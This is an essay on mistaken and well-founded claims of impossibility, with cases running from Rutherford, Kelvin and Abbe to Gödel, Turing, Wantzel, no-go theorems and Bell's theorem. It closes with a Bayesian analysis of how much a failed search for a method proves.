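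The version of Rutherford's remark that would make him wrong comes from A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, quoted in an editors' note to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). In it, Rutherford says that nobody can control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, "and I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". This is a hedged forecast about all later methods.

Rutherford had a good reason for scepticism. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing charged particles at them, but a nucleus is a tiny target and its positive charge repels positive particles, so nearly all of them failed to split one. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described an apparatus that gave protons an energy of 700 kilovolts, with which they split lithium. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts, some 24 times the energy of the proton that causes it. But if only one proton in a hundred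 million split a nucleus, the experimenters would use about four million times as much energy as they got back. In an interview for Web of Stories, a physicist who had heard Rutherford lecture recalled him arguing that the release of nuclear energy "will never happen" because it is so hard to get nuclei close to each other.

The argument applies only to charged particles. A neutron has no charge for a nucleus to repel, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Rutherford didn't overlook neutrons, since Nature's report of his talk predicts that they will be a very powerful weapon of research, but he seems not to have considered them as a source of power.

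Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in the newspaper. The report in The Times was mainly about accelerated protons and mentioned neutrons only briefly, according to the American Nuclear Society's article *Anniversary*. As Szilard told it, he was crossing Southampton Row in London when he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one neutron would produce two, two would produce four, and so on. Nobody would have to fire anything at the nuclei except to start the process. If no neutrons escaped, there would be about 10²⁴ of them after 80 rounds, enough to split every atom in 400 grams of uranium.

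Szilard had found the gap in Rutherford's argument, but he had not shown that atomic power was possible, because he didn't know whether any such element existed. His first candidate was beryllium. The published masses suggested that its nucleus could break apart, but the mass given for helium was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. He wanted someone to test all 92 elements. In *England 1933*, a typescript of his recollections, Szilard says that the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 this would have cost. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard patented the idea in 1934, but most of the reactions in the patent would not have worked.

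The missing fact was that uranium undergoes fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. Their discovery made it a serious question whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi to consider the possibility, but their colleague Isidor Rabi told him that Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked Fermi what he meant, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and put it at ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

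The story comes from Szilard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about human reasoning and the dangers of AI, uses it in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) to accuse Fermi of making up a number. Yudkowsky could find no physical reason for so low a figure. He thought physicists should have expected a chain reaction, given what they already knew, and that if one had been impossible, that would have been a new fact about nature.

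This criticism is too hard on Fermi. No known law ruled out a chain reaction, but that didn't make one likely. It depended on the average number of neutrons released per fission, which nobody had yet measured, and on how many of those neutrons the surrounding material would absorb. Known physics allowed either a high or a low value. Szilard's earlier attempt with beryllium had already failed. And events given a ten per cent chance should happen about one time in ten, so the outcome alone doesn't show that Fermi's estimate was bad.

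Yudkowsky later partly withdrew the charge in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, which reports an argument that every practical route to nuclear weapons depended on uranium-235. This isotope makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. If the Earth had contained much less of it, there might have been no bomb for a very long time, so Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may have been reasonable. In any case, Fermi went on to test the idea, helping to measure the neutrons within months and running the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942.

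### Kelvin on the Sun and the Earth

Kelvin used the physics of his day to calculate upper limits on the ages of the Earth and the Sun. Though he wasn't judging a technology, he ruled out the hundreds of millions of years that many geologists wanted for the Earth's history.

For the Sun, he reasoned that no chemical fuel could burn for long enough and that the only adequate source of heat was gravity. Matter that falls together gets hot. A ball of gas with mass M and radius R releases roughly GM²/R of energy as it forms, where G is the gravitational constant. If the Sun radiates energy at a rate L, the supply lasts about

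t = GM² / RL ≈ 30 million years.

The exact figure depends on how the mass is distributed inside the Sun and on how steadily it has shone. In 1862 Kelvin thought it most probable that the Sun had not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certain that it had not done so for 500 million. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and shines by fusing hydrogen into helium. Kelvin could not have known about fusion, because nobody discovered the atomic nucleus until about half a century later. But he did allow for that kind of possibility when he predicted how much longer the Sun would last, adding the condition that there were no "sources now unknown to us".

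His calculation for the Earth was different. Miners know that rock gets hotter with depth. Kelvin supposed that the Earth had started as a solid ball at one high temperature and had cooled ever since by conduction, the slow passage of heat through rock that stays where it is. If it started T degrees hotter than its surface is now, then after a time t the temperature just below the surface rises with depth at the rate

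G = T / √(πκt),

where G now stands for this gradient and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. One can measure G today and solve for t:

t = T² / (πκG²).

With T at 3,900 degrees Celsius, κ at 1.2 square millimetres per second and G at 36 degrees per kilometre, the answer is a little under 100 million years. Because the inputs were uncertain, Kelvin at first allowed anything from 20 million to 400 million years. By the 1890s he had narrowed the range to between 20 and 40 million years.

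In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, challenged Kelvin's assumption that the Earth's interior is solid and conducts heat no better than surface rock. In Kelvin's model, only the outermost hundred kilometres or so have cooled much after 100 million years. All the escaping heat comes from that thin layer, so it cools fast and the temperature gradient soon becomes gentle, which means that a steep gradient implies a young Earth. But if the material below can flow, it keeps carrying heat up to the crust, and the gradient stays steep for far longer. If a solid crust 50 kilometres thick covers a freely circulating interior, the gradient measured in mines is compatible with any age up to two or three billion years.

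Perry found the main fault in Kelvin's model a year before anyone discovered radioactivity, although many people think radioactivity refuted Kelvin. Perry needed no physics that Kelvin lacked. Radioactive elements do heat the Earth from within, and a full account should include their heat. But adding it would not have corrected the main fault in the model, because heat released deep inside a rigid Earth would take many billions of years to reach the surface by conduction.

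### Abbe's limit

In 1873 Abbe, a physicist at Jena, worked out how fine a detail a microscope can show. Light spreads as it passes through an opening, so a lens turns each bright point of the specimen into a small blur. Two points closer together than about

d = λ / (2n sin α)

merge into one. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, n the refractive index of the material between specimen and lens, and α half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects. For green light and the best lenses, d is about 180 nanometres. Many protein molecules are only a few nanometres across.

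Newcomb, for example, overextended this result. In the article on airships he wrote, correctly, that the nature of light sets a limit to the microscope. He then added that a single molecule was so small that its existence "could never be made known to us by any process whatever". Abbe's formula applies to lenses and light of a given wavelength, not to other processes. In the 1930s engineers built microscopes that use electrons, which have a far shorter wavelength than light, and from the 1950s physicists could form images of single atoms.

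Even with visible light there was a way round. Biologists often label a specimen with fluorescent molecules, which absorb light of one colour and give off another. In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed illuminating a spot of such molecules with one laser and surrounding it with a ring-shaped beam from a second, which makes the molecules at the rim give up their energy before they can fluoresce. Only those near the centre still glow. The resolution becomes roughly

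d = λ / (2n sin α · √(1 + I/Iₛ)),

where I is the intensity of the ring and Iₛ is the intensity needed to switch off about half the molecules. With a ring 99 times that strong, the smallest visible detail shrinks from 180 nanometres to 18.

In 2006 several groups, including those of Eric Betzig and Xiaowei Zhuang, published another method. They switched on a few scattered molecules at a time, so that the blurs did not overlap, and calculated the centre of each blur. The error in locating a centre is about s/√N, where s is the spread of the blur and N is the number of photons the camera collects. With a spread of 100 nanometres and 400 photons, the error is about 5 nanometres. The microscopist records the positions, switches those molecules off and others on, and repeats this thousands of times to map the whole specimen.

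Each molecule still makes a blur as wide as Abbe said it would. But his limit on the detail visible in a specimen assumed that neighbouring points all shine at the same time, which hardly anyone had thought to state.

### Which of these mistakes were reasonable?

The four cases and Comte's involve at least four kinds of error, and some verdicts contain more than one.

| Error | Where it occurred | What a critic could have asked at the time |
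|---|---|---|
| Relying on a false premise about nature | Comte on light; Kelvin on the solid Earth | What is the evidence for this premise? |
| Taking one method for all methods | Rutherford on charged particles; Newcomb on seeing molecules | Does the argument still work for a different tool, such as neutrons? |
| Treating a component as fixed | Newcomb on speed, engines and wings; users of Abbe's limit on the specimen | Which quantities in the formula can a designer change? |
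| Lacking physics that nobody had discovered | Kelvin on the Sun; Rutherford on fission | What would have to exist for the conclusion to be false? |

People at the time could have answered the questions in the first three rows, or at least looked for answers. The last question lets someone giving a verdict say what the verdict depends on, as Kelvin did for the Sun, but it doesn't lead anyone to the discovery.

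Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, drew a simpler distinction in *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, people have the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, they reason correctly from the facts they have, but vital facts are still undiscovered and they don't admit that such facts might exist. The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* quotes him on both. Clarke thought Newcomb had no excuse, since the basic facts of aeronautics were in print when he "proved" flight impossible. He thought Comte was less to blame, because no one could have imagined the spectroscope.

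Clarke is right about Newcomb, whose own writing contains the answer to his scaling argument. He is too lenient on Comte, since Fraunhofer had already published the spectra of stars. Clarke's distinction also fits single steps in an argument better than it fits people. Kelvin lacked a vital fact about the Sun, but he had the facts he needed about the Earth and chose the wrong model. Rutherford could have thought of neutrons but not of fission. "Nerve" is also a doubtful diagnosis for Newcomb, who was bold enough to imagine ships that cancel gravity. He went wrong because he expected progress to come from great discoveries and underrated what people could do with engines, cloth and wire.

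In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky asked readers for examples of mistaken pessimism, preferably about technology, in which the case for possibility really was weaker given what was known at the time. He could think of only two himself: Fermi's ten per cent estimate of the chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age.

One reader objected that Kelvin had only underestimated a number, which isn't pessimism. Another replied that a young Sun using up its gravitational energy would also die soon. One reader said the usual example is continental drift, whose first proposed mechanism was "complete nonsense". Geologists who rejected drift for that reason seem to have made a reasonable mistake, but it was about what had happened to the continents, not what anyone could do.

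The best technological candidate was graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Theorists had strong grounds for thinking that two-dimensional crystals were unstable, but in 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated one. A reader replied that the theory was correct for a free sheet, which does tend to curl up, and that the pessimists had forgotten that one can lay the sheet on a backing. If so, they made the same kind of mistake as people had made with Abbe's limit, applying a sound result about one arrangement to all arrangements.

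Another suggested example does not hold up when read in context. A reader cited Mortimer Taube, an expert on information retrieval, who wrote in 1960 that machines cannot play chess any more than they can play football. Someone who looked up the passage found that Taube meant a machine could not play in the full sense, which for him included seeing the board as a human player does. He had not denied that it could choose good moves. Computers were soon beating strong players, but no chess result refutes his argument, which is about the meaning of "play" and may be a poor one.

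Yudkowsky also proposed that a verdict should not count as mistaken if the technology took more than about seventy years to arrive. Abbe's contemporaries were not mistaken under that rule, because 121 years passed before Hell and Wichmann's proposal. A physicist who said in 1990 that no light microscope would ever separate two molecules 50 nanometres apart is harder to excuse, because lasers and fluorescent dyes were ordinary laboratory equipment by then, and Einstein had described in 1917 the process that Hell and Wichmann used to switch molecules off.

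## Which verdicts of impossibility have held, and what supports them?

On 8 September 1930 the mathematician David Hilbert told a meeting of German scientists in Königsberg that Comte had been unable to name an unsolvable problem because there is "no such thing as an unsolvable problem" (as translated in DeLancey's *Hilbert's Challenge*). Smith's *David Hilbert's Radio Address* explains that Hilbert was answering the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond. In 1872 du Bois-Reymond had told the same society that we must say *ignorabimus* ("we shall never know") about certain riddles, such as the nature of matter and force. Hilbert rejected this for mathematics and, in his opinion, for natural science too.

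This argument is weak, because Comte's choice of a bad example doesn't show that there are no good ones. But Hilbert's claim was also narrower than it sounds. He denied that there are questions we can never settle either way, but he accepted that some things can't be done. In *Mathematical Problems* (Hilbert, 1900), the lecture in which he set out problems for the new century, he counted a proof that something cannot be done as one way of solving a problem. His examples included squaring the circle and finding a general formula for equations of the fifth degree using only arithmetic and roots. He wrote that we sometimes fail because we seek a solution "under insufficient hypotheses or in an incorrect sense", and that we then have to show that no solution of that kind exists.

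### What Gödel refuted

The day before Hilbert spoke, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem at another conference in Königsberg. The University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert* calls Gödel's work a death blow to Hilbert's slogan, "We must know, we shall know", and reports that almost nobody in the room except John von Neumann noticed its importance.

The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a machine could check any proof. If such a system is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that nobody can prove or disprove within it. One can add that statement as a new axiom, but there will be another statement that nobody can prove or disprove in the enlarged system. Gödel's second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

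In 1928 Hilbert assumed that the standard axioms of arithmetic were complete, and he wanted mathematicians to prove the consistency of their subject by elementary means. If those were the aims of his programme, Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that it is infeasible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007).

Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that some statements cannot be proved in a particular system, though they may be provable in another. The theorems do not show that there is a problem nobody can solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* calls it a common misunderstanding that Gödel found truths that cannot be proved at all.

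In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Goodstein's theorem cannot be derived from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The theorem is about sequences of whole numbers. To build one, you write a number in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well, then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. You then write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it grows enormously, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944, using stronger axioms, that every such sequence reaches 0.

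Gödel himself remained an optimist. Barrow quotes his view that a question we cannot decide now "has meaning and may be decided in the future". The hardest case for that view is probably the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen later showed that they cannot prove it either. By Hilbert's standard of 1900 this is a kind of solution, since it shows that those axioms are insufficient. But it does not show whether the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians disagree about what further axioms would settle it, or even whether it has a truth value.

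Gödel refuted the hope that one fixed set of axioms could settle everything. He did not refute Hilbert's broader conviction that people can settle every definite question by some means or other, but neither Gödel's theorems nor Comte's mistake gives us much reason to accept it.

### How a proof covers methods nobody has thought of

Defenders of the argument from unknown future methods ask how anyone could rule out a method without knowing what it is. Alan Turing's work of 1936 on computing machines contains one of the clearest answers. Some computer programs finish and some run forever, and it would be useful to have a program that could always tell which. The usual modern version of the argument that there is no such program goes like this:

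1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program P and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D asks H what P does when its input is its own text. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D halts, D loops forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops.
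4. Either way H is wrong about D, which contradicts the supposition. So there is no such program as H.

The argument assumes only that H is a program and can therefore be part of a larger program, so it applies equally to the programs of 1936 and to those that people or machines will write in a thousand years.

Proving that no program can do something does not by itself show that no mechanical method can. Mathematicians had managed for centuries without a definition of "method", because anyone who claims that a method exists need only produce it. Proving that none exists requires a definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing proposed different definitions in the 1930s, and all of them turned out to be equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis, which holds that these definitions capture every mechanical method, is not a theorem. But getting around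 Turing's result would require a mechanical procedure that no computer can carry out, and nobody has described one.

The halting result also helps explain Gödel's. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements about programs and settled whether each program halts. Then one could build H by listing the system's proofs until one settled the given case. Since H is impossible, every formal system that proves only true statements about programs leaves some of these questions open. The program in an open case must run forever, because if it stopped, a record of its run would be a proof that it halts.

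Turing's proof excludes only a program that can tell correctly, in every case, whether a program halts, so it allows one that is right about nearly all the programs anyone cares about and gives no answer on the rest. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that most real programs are written so that it is fairly easy to see that they halt. For example, a program whose loops all have fixed limits must finish. Byron Cook at Microsoft worked on a system called TERMINATOR, which had good success at finding out whether a program could hang the operating system.

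Results of this type have since settled one of Hilbert's problems. In 1900 he asked for a method for deciding whether an equation such as x² + y² = 3 has a solution in whole numbers. (This one has none.) In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no general method exists.

### A narrower task than it sounds

Angle trisection shows that a proof of impossibility can be correct even when there is an easy way around it. In his 1837 proof, Pierre Wantzel turned a question about drawings into one about equations. Each new point in a straightedge-and-compass construction is where two lines, two circles, or a line and a circle cross, so finding its position never requires solving an equation above the second degree. Every length that can be constructed from a unit length can therefore be calculated from whole numbers using only addition,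 subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. It follows that the lowest-degree equation with whole-number coefficients for any such length has a degree that is a power of 2, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8.

To trisect an angle of 60 degrees, one would have to construct the length x = 2 cos 20°. The formula

cos 3θ = 4 cos³ θ − 3 cos θ

with θ = 20° gives

x³ − 3x − 1 = 0.

This equation could reduce to simpler ones only if 1 or −1 solved it, and neither does. Its degree is 3, which is not a power of 2, so nobody can construct x, however many steps they take.

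Trisecting an angle becomes easy if the ruler has two marks on it. Archimedes is usually credited with the method. Call the angle AOB, and draw a circle around O that passes through A and B. Extend the line AO beyond O. Make two marks on the ruler one radius apart. Then lay the ruler through B and, keeping it on B, slide it until one mark is on the circle, at C, and the other is on the extended line, at D. The angle at D is a third of angle AOB.

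To see why, let δ be the angle at D. The lengths DC, CO and OB are equal, so the triangles DCO and COB each have two equal angles. In DCO, the angle at O is also δ, so the exterior angle OCB is 2δ. In COB, the angle at B is then also 2δ. The angle AOB is an exterior angle of the large triangle DOB, so it equals the sum of the angles at D and B, which is 3δ.

One doesn't even need the marks if a very good approximation will do. Since

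1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3,

one can take a quarter of the angle by halving it twice, add a quarter of that quarter, and keep going. After ten rounds, the result for a 60-degree angle is off by about two hundred-thousandths of a degree, far less than the thickness of a pencil line. By Deutsch and Marletto's definition, which asks only for any accuracy short of perfection, trisecting an angle with straightedge and compasses is therefore possible. Wantzel ruled out an exact construction in a finite number of steps with two particular tools, and that verdict is as secure as any in mathematics. Anyone who took him to have shown that people cannot divide angles into three was mistaken.

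Lipton concludes that if no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, one should look carefully at methods of other kinds. He is especially wary of security proofs, where an opponent has every reason to look for them. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed sharing a secret key by sending single photons. An eavesdropper who measures a photon disturbs it, so the laws of quantum mechanics seemed to make undetected listening impossible. The physics was correct for single photons, but some real light sources occasionally send out several at once, and an eavesdropper can keep one and let the others pass.

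### Perpetual motion

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for trisecting the angle, doubling the cube or squaring the circle, or any machine presented as a perpetual motion machine. It said that perpetual motion was absolutely impossible because, even without friction or air resistance, a force could produce only an effect equal to its cause. It added that the search had ruined more than one family.

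The Academy was right on all four counts, although it had a proof for none of them. Wantzel proved it right about the angle and the cube 62 years later, and Ferdinand von Lindemann did the same for the circle in 1882. The mechanics of the day already supported its verdict on perpetual motion for the machines most inventors sent in. A typical design was a wheel with weights on hinged arms, which swing outwards on one side to give the weights there more leverage. After one full turn, each weight is back at the height where it started, so gravity has done no work overall. This is true of any arrangement of arms, so an examiner doesn't have to look for the flaw in each new one.

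But eighteenth-century mechanics did not cover a machine that turned motion into heat, heat into electricity and electricity back into motion. Nobody in 1775 could have shown that such a machine would not produce more work than it used. Hilbert describes how scientists filled this gap by asking, after searching in vain for a perpetual motion machine, what relations must hold between the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible. Each must convert into another at a fixed rate. If one route produced more heat than another from the same amount of work, someone could turn work into heat by the first route, turn the heat back into work by reversing the second, and end up with more work than they started with. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces and found about the same figure by several methods. The law of conservation of energy then explained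 why all the earlier machines had failed.

Conserving energy is not enough, though. A ship that cooled the sea and ran its engines on the heat would create no energy, and it would need no fuel. The second law of thermodynamics rules it out: no machine working in a cycle can take heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turn all of it into work. Doubts about this law lasted longer. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later called his demon, that opens a little door for fast molecules and shuts it for slow ones, and so makes one side of a box hot and the other cold without doing any work. Barrow notes that physicists did not fully dispose of such examples until 1961, with the thermodynamics of computation. In that year Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information gives off at least

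kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The demon has to record which molecules are fast, and to work in a cycle it must eventually clear its memory, which costs at least as much as it gained.

The evidence for these laws comes from every branch of physics and chemistry, and most of it has nothing to do with inventors' failures. Conservation of energy has survived a serious challenge. In one kind of radioactive decay, nuclei that each lose the same amount of energy emit electrons with widely varying energies. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy was conserved only on average. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried off the difference, and in 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it. Anyone who claims today to have built a perpetual motion machine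 is in effect claiming that a very large number of careful measurements are wrong, or that the law fails in circumstances nobody has examined. The second claim is not absurd, but a device made of magnets and wheels is unlikely to produce such circumstances.

### What a no-go theorem excludes

Physicists also prove impossibilities mathematically, from assumptions about the world. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, argues that they have often drawn the wrong conclusion from such proofs. He says a no-go theorem shows that several things cannot all be true, and the goal is only one of them. He illustrates this with a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published in 1967.

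| Element | What it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What people hope to achieve | Combining two kinds of symmetry into one |
| Physical assumptions | Claims about the world used in the proof | Any two particles scatter off each other at almost all energies |
| Mathematical structure | The mathematics that represents those claims | Lie algebras |
| Framework | The theory or model in which the proof takes place | S-matrix theory, which relates the particles that go into a collision to those that come out |
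| Background assumptions | Other well-supported physics the result must respect | Measurable quantities have real values (this mattered in a related proof of 1965) |

A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. External symmetries involve space and time, such as moving or rotating a whole experiment. Internal symmetries exchange one kind of particle for another. For instance, the strong nuclear force acts almost identically on protons and neutrons, so exchanging them has little effect. In the 1960s, physicists wanted a larger symmetry in which the external and internal kinds affect each other.

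One reason was a small discrepancy in mass. Let M be the operation that gives the square of a particle's mass, and let I be the operation that turns a proton into a neutron. If the two kinds of symmetry are independent, the order of the operations makes no difference, so MI = IM. Applied to a proton p of mass m, this gives

M(Ip) = I(Mp) = m²(Ip).

But Ip is a neutron, so the neutron must have exactly the same mass as the proton. In fact it is about 0.14 per cent heavier. Physicists hoped to explain the difference with a symmetry in which the order did matter. They also hoped to bring particles with different spins into one family. A scheme called SU(6) partly achieved this by combining eight particles with two spin states each and ten with four into a single group of 56 states, but it worked only for particles moving slowly enough that one can ignore relativity.

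Coleman and Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the two kinds of symmetry can only coexist without mixing. Roughly, when two particles collide, the conservation of energy and momentum fixes almost everything except the angle at which they fly apart. A further symmetry that mixed with space and time would allow only certain angles. But one of the conditions is that the chance of scattering varies smoothly with the angle, so it cannot be zero at nearly every angle. According to Dardashti, the theorem ended most of the discussion.

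Within seven years, three groups had combined the two kinds of symmetry anyway, in what is now called supersymmetry. They were Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino. All were working on other problems, and none of their first papers mentioned Coleman and Mandula. A Lie algebra relates two operations through the difference between their two orders, AB − BA. The three groups also used sums, AB + BA, which belong to a broader structure called a graded Lie algebra. A supersymmetry operation changes a particle's spin by half a unit, and two of them combined in such a sum amount to a shift in space and time.

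Coleman and Mandula worried about their conditions, and called one of them "both technical and ugly". But they did not list the assumption that turned out to be wrong. They took for granted that Lie algebras were the right way to represent symmetries, although mathematicians had described graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, more than ten years before Coleman and Mandula's paper.

The theorem still applies to every symmetry of the ordinary kind. The original hope of explaining why the neutron's mass differs from the proton's came to nothing, and physicists now explain the difference by the quarks inside the two particles. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius used the broader mathematics to prove that supersymmetry is essentially the only addition it allows. No one has detected the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts, so finding a way round the theorem has not shown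 that supersymmetry exists in nature.

Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", which point out what one might change in order to reach the goal. To read such a theorem as ruling out the goal, he argues, one would need to be certain of everything else in it. That is too strict, because a theorem can make a goal very improbable without making it impossible. If the goal can be reached, at least one of the assumptions must be false, so

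P(goal) ≤ P(assumption 1 is false) + P(assumption 2 is false) + …

If an impossibility proof rests on five assumptions, each 99 per cent certain, the goal it rules out has at most a 5 per cent chance of being possible. But people count only the assumptions they have noticed, so Coleman and Mandula's readers could have checked all five conditions carefully and still been far too confident.

Dardashti also argues from history, listing several other no-go theorems that physicists later got round. The list is a useful warning, but he chose cases that illustrate his point, so it can't show how often physicists get round such theorems.

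### Von Neumann's proof and Bell's

The longest dispute over a no-go theorem concerns quantum mechanics, which generally gives only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists suspected that further facts, called hidden variables, fix each result in advance. In 1932 von Neumann published an argument that he and many others took to be a proof that the theory could not be completed in this way.

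The weak point is von Neumann's assumption that the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, as an electron's spin shows. In suitable units, measuring the spin along either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity that is the sum of these two, which is measured along the diagonal and always gives +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fix every result, each average is just a single value, so the assumption requires the diagonal result to be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1. Such a sum can only be −2, 0 or 2, so there can be no hidden variables if the assumption holds for them.

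Quantum mechanics requires averages over many electrons to add up, but it gives no reason to think that the hidden values for a single electron must do so, especially when one has to turn the apparatus to measure the third quantity. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had assumed, without justification, a statement equivalent to what he wanted to prove. Few people noticed her objection. Dardashti reports that in 1963 Josef Maria Jauch and Constantin Piron, who did not know of it, still called the proof a "rather decisive answer". John Bell made the flaw widely known in 1966 and later called the proof "foolish", and David Mermin described the assumption as "silly" in 1993.

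By then there was a counterexample, which is a better refutation than any criticism of the proof. Louis de Broglie had presented a hidden-variable theory in 1927, five years before von Neumann's book, and in 1952 David Bohm had developed it into one that gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics.

Jeffrey Bub defended von Neumann in 2010, arguing that Bell had misread the proof. In his view, it establishes the important result that quantum measurements cannot all reveal values that the measured quantities already had. Bohm's theory fits this description, because in it the result of a spin measurement depends partly on the setup of the apparatus. Bub may well be right about what the mathematics shows, but the physicists who cited the proof for thirty years were wrong to believe that it ruled out hidden variables altogether.

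Bell went on to prove a theorem that has held up much better. Suppose two experimenters far apart each receive one of a pair of particles, and each chooses between two measurements with results of +1 or −1. Call the possible results A and A′ on one side, B and B′ on the other. If hidden variables fix all four, and neither experimenter's choice affects the other's result, then

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

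One of the brackets on the right is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages as high as 2√2, or about 2.83. Like Turing's argument, this one covers theories nobody has written down, because it uses only what they would all have in common. Here physicists could also test the prediction that conflicts with the goal, and they have found values above 2 in many experiments, including several in 2015 that closed the most important loopholes at the same time.

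Anyone who still wants hidden variables has to give up one of the assumptions behind Bell's theorem. Bohm's theory drops the assumption that distant choices have no effect. Others question whether the experimenters' choices are independent of the hidden variables. The verdict of impossibility also depends on exactly how the goal is worded. Michael Cuffaro points out, in work that Dardashti discusses, that Bell's theorem does not prevent an ordinary computer from reproducing the same statistics, since a programmer can let the result on one side depend on the choice made on the other.

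## How much does a failed search for a method prove?

When the Paris Academy stopped reading proposals for trisecting the angle, it had no proof that this was impossible, only about two thousand years of failed attempts by geometers. Proofs like Wantzel's and Turing's are rare, so people who call something impossible often have nothing better than a record of failures. The argument from no known method can still supply evidence, and we can roughly estimate how strong that evidence is.

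### The strength of an argument from ignorance

Someone argues from ignorance when they conclude that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or that it is true because nobody has shown it to be false. Textbooks list this as a fallacy, often with the example "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". But people reason the same way when they conclude that a drug is safe because many careful trials found no side effects, and hardly anyone objects.

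The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, to explain why some arguments from a lack of contrary evidence are stronger than others in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007). On their account, an argument's strength depends on how probable the conclusion was beforehand and on how likely the tests were to turn up contrary evidence if there was any. Fifty drug trials that find no harm are therefore stronger evidence of the drug's safety than one.

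The same analysis works for methods. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that X is impossible. Let d be the probability that the search would find a method if there is one. If X is impossible, the search is certain to fail. If X is possible, the search fails with probability 1 − d. So once it has failed, the probability that X is impossible is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

Suppose you start at even odds that no method exists (p = 0.5). If the search had only a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing method, its failure raises p to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.53, so you have learned almost nothing. If the search had a 90 per cent chance, its failure raises p to about 0.91.

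| Probability of impossibility before the search | After failure, d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Unless you were already certain either way, a failed search makes it more likely that the task is impossible, provided the search had some chance of finding a method if one existed. Giving failed searches no weight at all is therefore a mistake. But failure makes impossibility certain only if the search was sure to find any method that existed, as when an exhaustive check of noughts and crosses finds no strategy that guarantees a win.

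### Why searches miss methods that exist

Nobody can measure d directly, and people who have searched hard tend to overestimate it. Sometimes people have hardly searched at all. Nobody funded Szilard's survey of the elements, for example, so the lack of a known chain reaction in 1935 was very weak evidence that one was impossible.

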